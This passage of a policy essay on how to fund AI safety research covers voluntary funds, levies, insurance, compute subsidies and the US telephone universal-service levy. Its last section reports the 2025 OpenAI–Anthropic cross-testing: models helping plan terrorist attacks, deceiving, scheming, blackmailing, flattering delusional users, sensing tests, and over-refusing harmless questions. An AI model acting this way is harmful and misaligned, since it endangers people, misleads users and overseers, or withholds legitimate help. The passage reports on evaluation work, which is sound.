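Under a safety share, each developer does its own research, whereas under a separated obligation the developer pays and someone else does the work. American telephone carriers similarly pay into a fund that subsidises service in places that are expensive to reach. No law appears to charge AI developers for safety research in this way. Some developers have donated money, which gives some idea of what outside researchers do with it and how much companies will pay without being required to.

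### Two voluntary pools

In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI created the AI Safety Fund through the Frontier Model Forum, their joint industry body. Its purpose was to support independent researchers, mainly those developing tests for dangerous abilities in AI models. Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt and the Packard and McGovern foundations also contributed. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* (2023) gives a total of more than $10 million but doesn't state the companies' share.

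The Meridian Institute, an outside administrator, initially ran the AI Safety Fund. The fund's advisory committee was to include independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with grantmaking experience. Meridian invited the first grantees, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* (2024). The next round was competitive, and the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (2025) lists 11 winners from more than 100 proposals. They received over $5 million in total, an average of roughly $450,000 each.

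That announcement came about a year after the fund asked for proposals. In the meantime, Meridian had decided to close and the Frontier Model Forum had taken over the fund, so an industry body now manages money for research on its own members' models. In August 2026, the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page still listed only two rounds of grants. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

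The fund has paid for test materials that every developer can use. One is a set of 322 questions from the non-profit SecureBio that tests whether a model can help with practical problems in virology. Safety teams, regulators and academics can get the questions, whether or not their employers gave to the fund. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. When the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* (2025) described the prompts, they were still awaiting a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous.

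The Alignment Project is larger, and a government runs it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched it in July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that supports it. By February 2026 its funding had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* (2026) lists as other backers Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, several philanthropic funds, and British, Canadian and Australian public bodies.

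AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60 projects. If these projects shared the entire £27 million, the average grant would be £450,000. Some grantees also get computing power and advice from AISI's scientists.

AISI runs the selection, and the project's expert advisory board includes Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter. OpenAI says in Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026) that its money does not influence which projects are chosen. Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, so the donor and the fund are not completely separate, but the separation is much clearer than at the AI Safety Fund.

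Government control has not made the funding dependable. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, promised that a second round would open that summer. In August, AISI said on its *The Alignment Project* website that applications were closed and that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, although it expected to offer other academic grants. A research group can't hire people for five years if its funding depends on a round that may not happen. A statutory levy could give it more certainty if the legislature did not divert the money.

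### How small the gifts are

OpenAI's finance chief said in early 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. At that rate, its $7.5 million gift to the Alignment Project equals a little over three hours of revenue. The AI Safety Fund's initial $10 million came from four companies and several philanthropic donors. Spread over the three years since the fund's launch, that is about $3.3 million a year.

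Even a low levy could raise more than the Alignment Project has. If the rate were 0.1% of revenue, a company with annual revenue of $20 billion would pay $20 million a year, over half of what the project has raised from all its contributors. A company with revenue of $500 million, the threshold for SB 53's main duties, would pay $500,000.

Developers that give little to outsiders may prefer to spend the money on their own teams, so small gifts do not prove that they neglect safety. But a developer can use the virology questions or read a grantee's paper without giving anything, as the theory of free riding predicts. Google, for example, helped start the AI Safety Fund but is not on Computer Weekly's list of Alignment Project backers.

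### Anthropic's gift of stock

In October 2026 Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* (2026) reports that the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline that Anthropic has not disclosed. The fund, the co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity, and a programme that matches employees' donations would together dedicate about 20% of the company's shares to public purposes.

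For every $100 billion that Anthropic is worth, a 5% holding would be worth $5 billion, or 500 times the original AI Safety Fund. If the baseline were $100 billion and the company's value rose by half, a 7% holding would be worth $10.5 billion. Spending 1% of a $5 billion fund each year would provide $50 million, more than the Alignment Project's entire budget.

None of this money is reserved for safety research. Anthropic's examples of possible uses are donations to non-profits, payments to particular groups of people and help with the effects of AI on jobs. It has ruled out lobbying and political donations. A grant could presumably go to safety researchers at a non-profit or to an unrelated charity such as a food bank. According to the blog thezvi, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has listed the contribution among the costly things the company has done for safety. Giving away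 5% of the company is costly, but the benefit to safety depends on decisions that Anthropic has yet to announce.

The fund will be a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and the value of its assets will rise and fall with Anthropic's share price. If the fund paid for research showing that Anthropic's models were dangerous, it could reduce the value of those assets. Selling the shares early would reduce this conflict of interest, but Anthropic would still own the fund. Anthropic says it will publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months.

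### Who pays for public oversight and computing

New York's RAISE Act, a frontier AI law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, is closer to a compulsory charge. It creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and appears to let the department bill each large developer for a share of the office's costs. The charge would pay for supervision, not research, but a state that already bills developers annually could add a research levy without building a new collection system.

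As in the earlier example of the small entrant, how much a small developer pays depends largely on how the department divides the bill. If the office cost $10 million a year and covered three developers with revenue of $20 billion each and one with $500 million, the smallest would pay $2.5 million a year under an equal split but about $83,000 under a split by revenue.

California's SB 53 would use public money, rather than a charge on developers, to create CalCompute, a publicly owned cloud computing cluster meant to support research that benefits the public and expand access to computing power. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a 14-member consortium to deliver a plan by January 2027 that includes the cluster's cost and possible funding sources. The CalCompute provisions take effect only if the state appropriates money for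 them. If the University of California hosts the cluster, it may accept private donations.

Taxpayers would therefore pay most of CalCompute's cost unless donors contributed or the legislature added a levy. The cluster also isn't reserved for safety research. Safety researchers would have to compete for time with people working on medicine or wildfire forecasting, and a start-up might use it to build more capable models.

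### Letting developers choose the projects

Someone has to decide which projects a levy should fund. Officials may not know which projects are useful, while developers know more but have commercial interests. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a system in which developers spend their own money on projects they choose and the government adds to their contributions.

The government would raise its share of the money by charging developers a compulsory fee for every training run above a set size. In return, it would cover losses from disasters too large for private insurers. Officials would estimate the damage various disasters would cause, and experts, including the developers, would estimate their probabilities in a regular survey. The fee would rise with the expected harm.

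Developers would have a reason to understate the danger. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee and having independent experts greatly outnumber developers. He would also pay respondents for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted, a technique called the Bayesian Truth Serum. In theory, someone who expects most others to answer honestly then does best by answering honestly too, unless they have another reason to lie.

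Much depends on getting these estimates right. Trout points out that the US government charged nuclear operators according to the maximum power of each plant, which gave them no reason to run an existing plant more carefully. A levy on AI revenue could pay for research, but it would have the same weakness, because it would charge a careless developer no more than a careful one with the same revenue. The government could not compensate anyone after an existential disaster either, as Trout acknowledges, so for those risks the fee is insurance in name only and works as a tax on danger.

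To spend the fees, he recommends quadratic funding, which Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl set out in 2019. Developers and partner research institutions propose projects, and each developer gives as much as it likes to any of them. If developer $i$ gives $c_i$, the project receives

$$F = \left(\sum_i \sqrt{c_i}\right)^2$$

The government pays the difference between $F$ and total gifts. The table shows how this works, with amounts in millions of dollars.

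| Gifts to the project | Total gifts | Government adds | Project receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer gives 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Three developers give 3 each | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| Two developers give 25 each | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Two give 25 each and an entrant gives 1 | 51 | 70 | 121 |

A project that helps only one developer gets no public money. A small entrant can also have real influence, because its contribution of 1 brings in another 20 from the government.

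The formula is designed to remove the incentive to free ride. When three developers give equal amounts, one more dollar from any of them raises the project's funding by three dollars. Each therefore keeps giving until another dollar of research is worth only a third of a dollar to it. The last dollar of research is then worth one dollar to the three combined, so they stop at the same level of funding they would have chosen jointly.

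But the calculation includes only the people who contribute. In the earlier worked example, it would count the developers' combined gain of 120 and ignore the public's 200. Trout's fee is meant to correct this by lowering what developers owe when research makes a disaster less likely. But if the survey misses a danger, developers will have too little reason to fund research on it, and the government will add too little as well.

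Free riding can also persist when a project can only go ahead if it is fully funded. In the version of that project that costs 60, three developers could give about 6.7 each and the government would add the other 40. If one developer then withdrew, funding would drop to about 27 and the project would fail, so each has a strong reason to stay in. But two developers could also give 15 each, which the government would double to 60, and the third would benefit without contributing.

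Fraud would be a more serious problem. A developer that gives 30 in its own name attracts no public money, but if it secretly gives 10 through each of three organisations, the project receives 90. Trout says the system would need protection against disguised donors and developers that agree to back each other's projects. This could be difficult to police because there are only a handful of developers, and research institutions may depend on their money. He also accepts that the survey method and the funding formula need more testing.

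### Buying research through an insurer

Trout's 2025 insurance proposal, discussed earlier, would leave the choice of research to an insurer. The law would require developers to insure against catastrophic harm but not routine failures, which customers already punish. It would also ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the single company they insure. Since there are only a few major developers, Trout hopes they would form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual.

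The mutual would set premiums, inspect its members and refuse to cover those that did not follow its safety rules. It would also have a reason to pay for research if each developer's gain of 40 in the worked example takes the form of lower expected claims. An insurer covering only one developer would save 40 from a project that cost 60 and would not fund it, but a mutual covering all three would save 120, leaving it 60 better off after paying for the whole project. The mutual could then require members to use the results as a condition of cover, whereas a university can publish its results but cannot require developers to use them.

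One advantage over a levy is that nobody has to set a research budget by law. The insurer spends more when it expects research to prevent more claims. But it saves only what it would otherwise have paid out. If a policy covers the first $1 billion of damage, the insurer gains nothing from research that reduces a $50 billion disaster to a $20 billion one. The mutual might also keep useful findings from companies outside it, making the findings a club good. Publishing them would protect more people, but the members would then be paying for research that uninsured foreign rivals could use.

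Insurance can also make accidents more likely, since a company has less reason to avoid a loss it will not fully bear. Trout's case depends on the insurer's inspections and research outweighing that effect. In other industries, insurers have sometimes failed to achieve this because they charged too little to win customers or encouraged them to follow checklists without reducing risk. A single mutual would not have to undercut other insurers, but the developers would own it and might prefer inspectors who did not ask for expensive changes.

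### When subsidies reduce safety

A government could also return the levy to developers as cheaper computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study what happens when developers can use subsidised computing for whatever they like. Each developer in their model splits its computing power between performance and safety:

$$p = B X_p^{\beta} \qquad\qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha}\, p^{-\theta}$$

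Here $X_p$ and $X_s$ are the computing power used for performance, $p$, and safety, $s$, where $s$ is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster. $A$ and $B$ measure how productive the research is, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how well it scales with computing power. The important term is $\theta$, which measures how much harder a model is to make safe as its performance improves. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning a prize, but a disaster destroys the prize and hurts everyone.

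Doubling both kinds of computing multiplies a developer's safety odds by $2^{\alpha-\theta\beta}$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both one half, the odds improve by about 19% when $\theta$ is 0.5. When $\theta$ is 1.5, they fall by about 16%, because the extra safety work doesn't offset the added risk from the more powerful model. Even if identical competitors can adjust the split between the two kinds of computing, cheaper computing makes them less safe whenever $\theta$ is greater than $\alpha/\beta$.

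Subsidising one developer can also reduce safety. Unless $\theta$ is low, a modest discount on computing power leads to more spending on performance, and safety falls. A very large discount raises safety, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can put its subsidised computing power into safety. The probability of avoiding disaster then approaches 100%, but only because the government has in effect chosen the winner and ended competition.

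In the model, subsidising the more careful developer reliably helps only if that developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Subsidising a developer that is just a little more careful often makes matters worse, since its rival may respond by cutting corners. If "careful" means expecting a disaster to do more harm, it is often better to subsidise the less careful developer. That developer can then compete a little less hard, and the careful one will not give up as much safety to keep pace.

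Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by solving the model for many sets of parameter values, but did not prove them. The model does not let developers enter or leave the market. It also assumes a fixed prize, although a more capable AI model would probably be worth more. If better performance earned a larger prize, even a huge subsidy might not make the favoured developer safe.

If the model is right, levy money should stay out of developers' general computing budgets. Grants to a university don't directly help any developer win the race. Giving developers free computing power reserved for safety is riskier, because a developer could move its existing safety work onto the free chips and use its own chips for performance. Collecting the levy as a tax on all computing power would raise the price of computing, which in this model improves safety when $\theta$ is high but reduces it when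 $\theta$ is low. Exempting safety computing would solve that problem but give developers another reason to relabel other work as safety.

### Can outsiders do the work?

The objection to paying outsiders is that they may lack the models, people and computing power that the best safety research needs. The AI Safety Fund's rules support the concern about access to models. In 2024 the fund would pay only for research on models already deployed, which excluded work on a model before release, when a bad result could still change the developer's plans.

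OpenAI made a similar distinction when it gave money to the Alignment Project. It said frontier developers were uniquely placed to do research that requires advanced models and large-scale computing, while independent teams could explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap." OpenAI has an interest in keeping some of this work in-house, but the distinction seems sound. The Alignment Project covers fields such as game theory, cryptography and computational complexity, where researchers can make progress without access to the internals of a commercial model. A levy could pay for that work and for evaluation tools, while developers ran the experiments that only they could.

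For other projects, a legislature could require developers to provide access as well as money. Outside researchers might work on a developer's premises or through a secure connection, under rules about what they could publish. In the worked example, such access cut the outside body's cost by 40%. Developers would object that every additional person with access could leak trade secrets or dangerous information. Limiting access to a few approved institutions would reduce that risk, but it would also reduce the variety that makes outside research attractive.

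Computing power is easier to supply. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Training a frontier model costs more than a thousand times as much, but researchers can adapt an existing model instead. However, findings on open models may not hold for the most capable closed models, so a levy that funded only this work would leave a gap in research on the models that may be most dangerous.

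Many people seem to want to do the research. AISI turned away more than 700 applications, although nobody outside the selection process knows how many were good. Keeping the best researchers may be harder. The Alignment Project's largest grants are £1 million per project, far less than some Anthropic employees have reportedly made from stock options. A levy large enough to fund competitive pay for established researchers might mostly move them out of developers' safety teams. Training new researchers would increase the total number more, but would take years.

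Researchers' independence is a reason to prefer a levy to the existing voluntary pools. A grantee hoping for another donation has a reason not to embarrass the donors, whereas developers must pay a levy regardless of the findings. A developer could still punish a critic by withdrawing access to its models, so the law would have to protect access as well as funding.

A central fund avoids paying three developers to do the same project, but it can't prevent researchers from duplicating work it doesn't know about. If a developer has tried a method and kept the failure to itself, a university may spend £1 million finding out that the method doesn't work. Requiring developers to tell the fund in confidence which approaches they have tried would cost them little, and might save more money than a higher levy would raise.

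## US telephone service, from one company's duty to an industry levy

For much of the twentieth century, AT&T ran most of the US telephone network as a regulated monopoly. It served places where a phone line cost more than the customer paid, and covered the losses with profits from other services, a practice called cross-subsidy. Revenue from phone customers also supported Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, where scientists invented the transistor in 1947. AT&T's duty to serve costly customers was a bundled obligation, because the company both provided the service and paid for it. AT&T funded Bell Labs by choice, and could easily afford to because its customers had no other phone company to switch to.

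The subsidies were mostly hidden in phone prices. While AT&T was a monopoly, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national regulator, relied on a patchwork of "implicit and explicit subsidies," according to Judge Edith Brown Clement's opinion in *Consumers' Research v. Federal Communications Commission* (2026). Starting in the 1970s, rivals such as MCI entered the long-distance business, where AT&T earned much of the money that kept local service cheap.

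### Why entry breaks a cross-subsidy

Suppose AT&T has 80 city customers who cost $20 a month each to serve and 20 rural customers who cost $70 each. Its total monthly cost is $3,000, so it breaks even by charging everyone $30 a month. Each city customer pays $10 more than the service costs, and each rural customer pays $40 less.

A rival now offers service for $25, but only in the city. AT&T can't match that price without losing money overall, because it still has to serve the countryside. As city customers leave, those who remain have to cover the same rural losses.

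| City customers AT&T keeps | Its monthly cost | Price at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | $3,000 | $30.00 |
| 40 | $2,200 | $36.67 |
| 10 | $1,600 | $53.33 |
| 0 | $1,400 | $70.00 |

Each price rise gives more city customers a reason to leave. The rival can profit even if its costs are higher than AT&T's. If it charges $25 and spends $24 to serve a customer whom AT&T could serve for $20, it makes $1, while society spends $4 more on the same phone calls.

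A levy can keep the subsidy without protecting the monopoly. The government could charge $10 a month for every city line, whichever company supplies it, and pay $40 to whichever company serves a rural customer. The rival with costs of $24 would then have to charge at least $34 in the city, against AT&T's $30, and would fail. A rival with costs of $15 could charge $25 and win customers because its costs are lower than AT&T's.

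A required safety share for AI developers would be less vulnerable to new competitors than AT&T's duty was, because entrants covered by the law would have to meet it too. Developers outside the law, such as foreign companies or firms below its size threshold, could still undercut those it covers. In the phone example, the subsidy makes up a third of the city price, so an entrant without that duty could charge much less than AT&T. If extra safety research cost a developer 2% of its revenue, an uncovered rival would have a much smaller advantage.

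### Section 254 and the separate fund

In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress opened phone service to wider competition and made its subsidies explicit. Section 254 of the U.S. Code's telecommunications title requires every carrier that provides interstate service to contribute to these subsidies on an "equitable and nondiscriminatory basis". The FCC may exempt carriers whose contributions would be negligible and may extend the duty to other kinds of provider if the public interest requires it. Only approved carriers can receive money for serving high-cost areas, and they must spend it on the service it is meant to support.

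The resulting Universal Service Fund has four programmes. One usually takes $9.25 a month off a low-income customer's phone bill, and another pays carriers to operate in areas that are expensive to serve. A third subsidises connections for schools and libraries, and the fourth does the same for rural health care. The FCC set up a private non-profit company, the Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), to collect the contributions and distribute the money.

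Section 254 also contains a small pay-or-play rule. A carrier that gives a school the required discount may subtract the discount from its contribution or claim reimbursement from the fund. An AI levy could similarly let developers deduct the cost of approved public research, though a regulator would find that cost harder to check than a school's phone discount.

Congress did not fully replace hidden subsidies with open ones, although Clement writes that it eliminated implicit subsidies "altogether". Section 254 also forbids a long-distance company from charging its rural customers more than its urban ones. If rural calls cost more to carry, its urban customers still cover part of the difference through their bills.

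### A rising rate on shrinking revenue

Each quarter the FCC sets the percentage of revenue that carriers must pay:

$$\text{contribution rate} = \frac{\text{the fund's expected costs}}{\text{carriers' expected interstate and international revenue}}$$

Carriers may pass the charge on to their customers, so phone users pay most of it. The rate began at about 3%, according to Westling's opinion article *A Floppy-Disk Fund for a Broadband World*. By early 2022 it was 25.2%, according to the Supreme Court. Most of the later figures come from USAC's *Contribution Factors*.

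| Quarter | Contribution rate |
|---|---|
| January–March 2022 | 25.2% |
| January–March 2023 | 32.6% |
| January–March 2024 | 34.6% |
| January–March 2025 | 36.3% |
| January–March 2026 | 37.6% |
| July–September 2026 | 38.8% |
| October–December 2026 | 42.0% |
| January–March 2027 (proposed) | 48.3% |

At the proposed rate, a customer with $10 of interstate calls could pay an extra $4.83. The levy doesn't apply to local calls or internet access.

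The fund's spending has stayed roughly flat, at about $8 billion a year (Neenan, *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027*, 2026), while its revenue base has shrunk. Telecommunications Law Professionals' *FCC Announces Proposed USF Q1 Contribution Factor* (2025) gives expected revenue of $7.60 billion for the first quarter of 2026, or $5.49 billion after adjustments. The main adjustment removes the surcharges that carriers collect from customers, so that carriers don't pay the levy on money collected to cover it. For the third quarter, the adjusted figure was $5.17 billion, according to the same law firm's *FCC Announces Proposed USF Q3 Contribution Factor* (2026).

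Multiplying these figures by the contribution rates gives costs of about $2.06 billion for the first quarter and $2.01 billion for the third. Costs fell slightly, but the rate still rose because revenue fell by about 6%. The proposed 48.3% rate is harder to explain by falling revenue alone. If quarterly costs were still $2 billion, adjusted revenue would have to be only $4.1 billion, a fifth less than two quarters earlier. Higher costs or a correction for earlier quarters may therefore account for part of the increase.

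As the revenue base shrinks, each further loss of revenue raises the levy rate by more. A fund that needs $2 billion a quarter must charge 10% on a base of $20 billion and 40% on a base of $5 billion. Losing $1 billion of revenue adds about half a percentage point to the first rate and 10 points to the second.

Westling attributes the decline to customers moving from phone calls to services outside the levy. A high rate gives them another reason to move, and it gives companies that sell calls and internet access together a reason to assign more of the package price to internet access. This resembles the relabelling problem with a safety share, except that the company relabels its revenue rather than its research.

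Westling would cut spending before charging anyone new. He argues that some payments reward rural companies for keeping old copper networks, and that other federal programmes already pay for broadband in unserved areas. He also objects that a charge on broadband would be the same for a household earning $20,000 as for one earning $2 million. Cutting spending would lower the rate for a while, but if revenue kept falling, the rate would rise again.

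Congress has spent years discussing who else should contribute. Neenan's *USF Working Group 'Getting Closer and Closer' to Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that broadband providers and big technology companies each say the other should pay, and that the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, supports including technology companies. Keith's *USF Reform Could Put Hyperscalers, Data Centers on the Hook* (2026) reports that owners of large data centres may have to pay too. Some AI companies could therefore be subsidising rural broadband before any law requires them to fund safety research.

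An AI levy would need a base that keeps up with changes in how companies sell AI. If the levy covered only direct sales of access to models, a developer could build its model into office software and report most of the price as software revenue. A levy on total revenue would be harder to avoid, but it would also charge companies for sales that have little to do with AI, such as those of a large advertising business.

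### Challenges in court

Consumers' Research, a non-profit organisation, challenged the 25.2% rate for early 2022, arguing that Congress had given the FCC too much of its lawmaking power. In 2024 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit agreed by 9 votes to 7. It objected to the combination of Congress's broad grant of power to the FCC and the FCC's reliance on USAC.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3 in June 2025, in an opinion by Justice Elena Kagan. Section 254 requires contributions to be "sufficient" for universal service. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Preserves Federal Universal Service Program* (2025) explains that the Court read this word as both a minimum and a maximum, so the FCC can't raise unlimited sums for whatever it likes. According to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*, the Court also held that the FCC had kept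 the power to decide and relied on USAC only for non-binding advice. Hogan Lovells' *US Supreme Court upholds FCC's Universal Service Fund framework* notes that Justice Neil Gorsuch, in dissent, treated the contributions as a tax.

The ruling is encouraging for levies, but it may not protect one that pays for safety research. The FCC can estimate what it costs to connect a rural town and raise no more than that. Nobody knows how much research is sufficient to make AI safe, so the word "sufficient" would limit a regulator much less. Congress could avoid much of this argument by writing a rate or a maximum into the law.

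USAC's legal status is now in doubt for another reason. In October 2026 a panel of the Fifth Circuit ruled that the FCC had broken a law on government corporations by creating USAC without specific permission from Congress. The ruling directly cancels only the rate for the last quarter of 2025, but Lide and Stokes (2026), in *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC*, point out that its reasoning undermines USAC itself, which has run the fund for nearly 30 years.

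On 30 November the FCC asked the full court to rehear the case, warning that the decision could disrupt the fund as soon as it took effect. According to Neenan's *FCC, Others Appeal Fifth Circuit Ruling Against USF Administrator* (2026), the decision was expected to take effect the following week. A legislature that wanted an outside body to manage AI safety money could avoid this problem by creating or naming the body in the statute.

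### When companies can choose to pay

A government can impose a levy without deciding in advance which company will serve costly customers. In *Allocating and funding universal service obligations in a competitive market*, Choné, Flochel and Perrot compare two policies, pay-or-play and restricted entry. Pay-or-play lets an entrant either serve some of these customers or contribute money instead. Under restricted entry, the incumbent must serve them and the entrant may not. A working version of the article, *Allocating and Funding Universal Service Obligations in a Competitive Network Market*, gives Australia as an example of pay-or-play.

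The phone example helps show why pay-or-play does better in their model when the law requires only that everyone can get service. Suppose an entrant using radio links can serve 10 of the 20 rural customers for $50 a month each, compared with AT&T's $70. Letting it serve them saves $200 a month, which restricted entry would prevent. If radio links would instead cost the entrant $90 per customer, it can pay and leave the work to AT&T, so restricting entry gains nothing.

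A ban on price differences between places can cancel this advantage, probably because serving rural customers then gives the entrant less reason to cut its price in the city. Suppose it has 40 city customers and is considering a $1 cut in its monthly price. If it serves only the city, the cut costs it $40 a month on its existing customers. If it also has 10 rural customers and must charge everyone the same, the cut costs $50. City customers may therefore lose more than the radio links save.

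Regulators usually estimate the cost of universal service and pay the provider that amount, but Gautier and Wauthy (2012) argue that the payment scheme changes how companies behave and leads to overcompensation. In the phone example, the regulator might calculate AT&T's rural loss at $800 and charge entrants to cover it. If the charge led entrants to raise their city prices, and AT&T earned $100 more there as a result, a payment of $800 would be $100 too much. A fund that repaid all of an AI developer's research costs could also overpay if the research improved the developer's products.

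### Bell Labs and the 1956 patent decree

Section 254 replaced AT&T's cross-subsidy for customers who were expensive to serve, but it created no levy to fund the kind of research that Bell Labs did. As a monopoly, AT&T could keep much of the benefit of better telephone technology, because there were few other phone companies to copy it. It had less to gain from inventions that were useful in other industries, and its patents could stop other companies from using those inventions.

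The US government sued AT&T, then known as the Bell System, for shutting competitors out of the telephone equipment market. A 1956 consent decree settled the case and required AT&T to license all its existing patents without charge, including those unrelated to telephones.

In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) measured what other inventors did with this access. They compared how often later patents cited Bell's patents with how often they cited closely matched patents from other companies, which the decree did not affect. The matched patents give an estimate of how many citations Bell's would have received without the decree. In their 2017 working paper, they estimated that free licensing increased follow-on innovation by 17%, mainly through young and small companies.

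The lasting increase occurred only outside telecommunications. Watzinger and colleagues take this as a sign that Bell could still exclude competitors from the telephone equipment market. Bell made its own equipment and owned most of the phone companies that might have bought a rival's, so a start-up with a better switch would have had few customers even with free use of Bell's patents. A start-up using the transistor in another industry didn't need Bell as a customer.

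The comparison with matched patents is much stronger evidence than a rise in citations after 1956, which a general boom in electronics could have caused. But some inventors might have switched from other companies' patents to Bell's because Bell's were free. That would raise citations to Bell and lower citations to the comparison group, making the effect on total innovation look too large. Citation counts also exclude inventions that nobody patented.

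For AI safety, the decree suggests that sharing works best when the recipient can use the result without the owner's help. A rival developer can apply a published safety method to its own models. A small company that builds monitoring tools is more like the telephone start-up, because it may have no business unless a large developer gives it access or buys its product. A duty to publish would therefore help the rival more than the small company.

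The free licences covered only patents Bell already had, so they could not reduce the effort that had gone into those inventions. Bell also had to license later patents but could charge reasonable royalties. A duty to publish AI safety research would apply to future discoveries, with no royalties in return, which strengthens the case for also requiring developers to do a minimum amount of research.

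### What a regulator can count

Phone service is fairly easy for a fund to buy because a regulator can count the households with a connection, compare rural and urban prices, and stop paying a carrier whose lines don't work. A fund for safety research could count papers, staff and computing hours, but none of these measures how many accidents the research will prevent. A year spent showing that a method fails might save other researchers a lot of time, but to outsiders it could look much the same as a year of poor work.

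Phone service also differs from safety research because each line serves one household, while a single safety method can serve every developer. The phone company can disconnect a household, although everyone else on the network gains a little from being able to call it. Reaching twice as many households takes roughly twice as many lines, so a fund can pay for each one.

This makes pay-or-play harder to apply to research. A phone regulator can give an entrant credit for each rural customer it serves, whatever the company spends on the connection. Safety research has no similar unit, so an AI regulator would probably have to give credit for spending. A developer that solved a problem for $10 million would receive less credit than one that spent $50 million and failed.

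## OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other's models

A regulator can check whether one company has tested another's model more easily than it can count safety research. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. No law required the exchange. The companies bartered, each spending staff time to test its rival's models and getting its own models tested in return.

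### Access and methods

Anthropic tested OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, as well as o3 and o4-mini, which reason through a problem before answering. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison. Each used the other's public API, which customers' software uses to send requests to a model, so neither tested the other's models before their release.

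The companies relaxed some of the safety filters outside the models because the filters would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore describe the models alone, and ordinary users of ChatGPT or Claude may have had more protection.

OpenAI could study the written reasoning of Anthropic's Opus 4, which OpenAI (2025) quotes at length. It found that o3 was usually explicit in its reasoning when it planned to lie, whereas Opus 4 often avoided the language of deception while deceiving. Anthropic could not make this comparison itself. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) explains that Anthropic could not use tests that depend on a model's private reasoning.

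### What the tests found

Anthropic relied mainly on an automated auditor, a version of Opus 4 without the usual refusals. The auditor played the user in thousands of invented situations, and another copy of Claude scored the conversations. After the auditor gave them instructions that encouraged cooperation, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with planning terrorist attacks and making drugs, and a simple direct request was usually enough. Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more, and o3 and Sonnet 4 were the most cautious.

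Anthropic also ran a second auditor 50 times on each model, letting it choose its own lines of attack. This time o3 did no better than the Claude models. The ranking depended partly on the test, even though Anthropic designed both tests.

A cautious model may also refuse harmless requests. In Anthropic's extreme scenarios, o3 scored high for inappropriate refusals in about 4% of conversations and Sonnet 4 in less than 1%. Every model except o3 also showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially likely to encourage simulated users who seemed delusional, generally after advising them to seek help for a few turns.

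In OpenAI's tests on factual questions without internet access, the Claude models refused to answer as much as 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often and made more false statements. On one set of short questions, the Claude models and o3 had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers when they did answer.

Suppose two models are each right on half of the questions they answer. Out of 100 questions, one refuses 70 and gives 15 right and 15 wrong answers, while the other refuses 4 and gives 48 of each. The first looks safer if the tester counts errors, and the second looks more useful if the tester counts correct answers. A company that wanted to embarrass its rival could report only the measure that made the rival look worse, without publishing any false numbers, but OpenAI published both sides of the trade-off.

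OpenAI found almost no overall difference between the two companies' models on scheming, where a model takes a forbidden action or lies about what it has done. It used 13 simulated settings, with 100 runs in each. In one, an agent had to promise not to use a powerful tool and then faced a situation where the tool would be useful. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least. Some models inferred that they were probably being tested, which makes their good behaviour harder to interpret.

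Both companies warned against using the results to rank the models. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, which was part of the reason GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of conversations. Anthropic also had to alter a blackmail scenario before it could run o3, so o3's blackmail rate of 9% of samples isn't comparable with other models' rates. OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. After checking many of the answers by hand, it concluded that errors by its automated grader explained most of the Claude models' apparent disadvantage against o3.

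The scores are now only of historical interest. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was much better on sycophancy, false answers and misuse. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.1 made significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy. Both companies have since released several generations of models, and neither has published results from a second exchange of this kind.

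### Who gained

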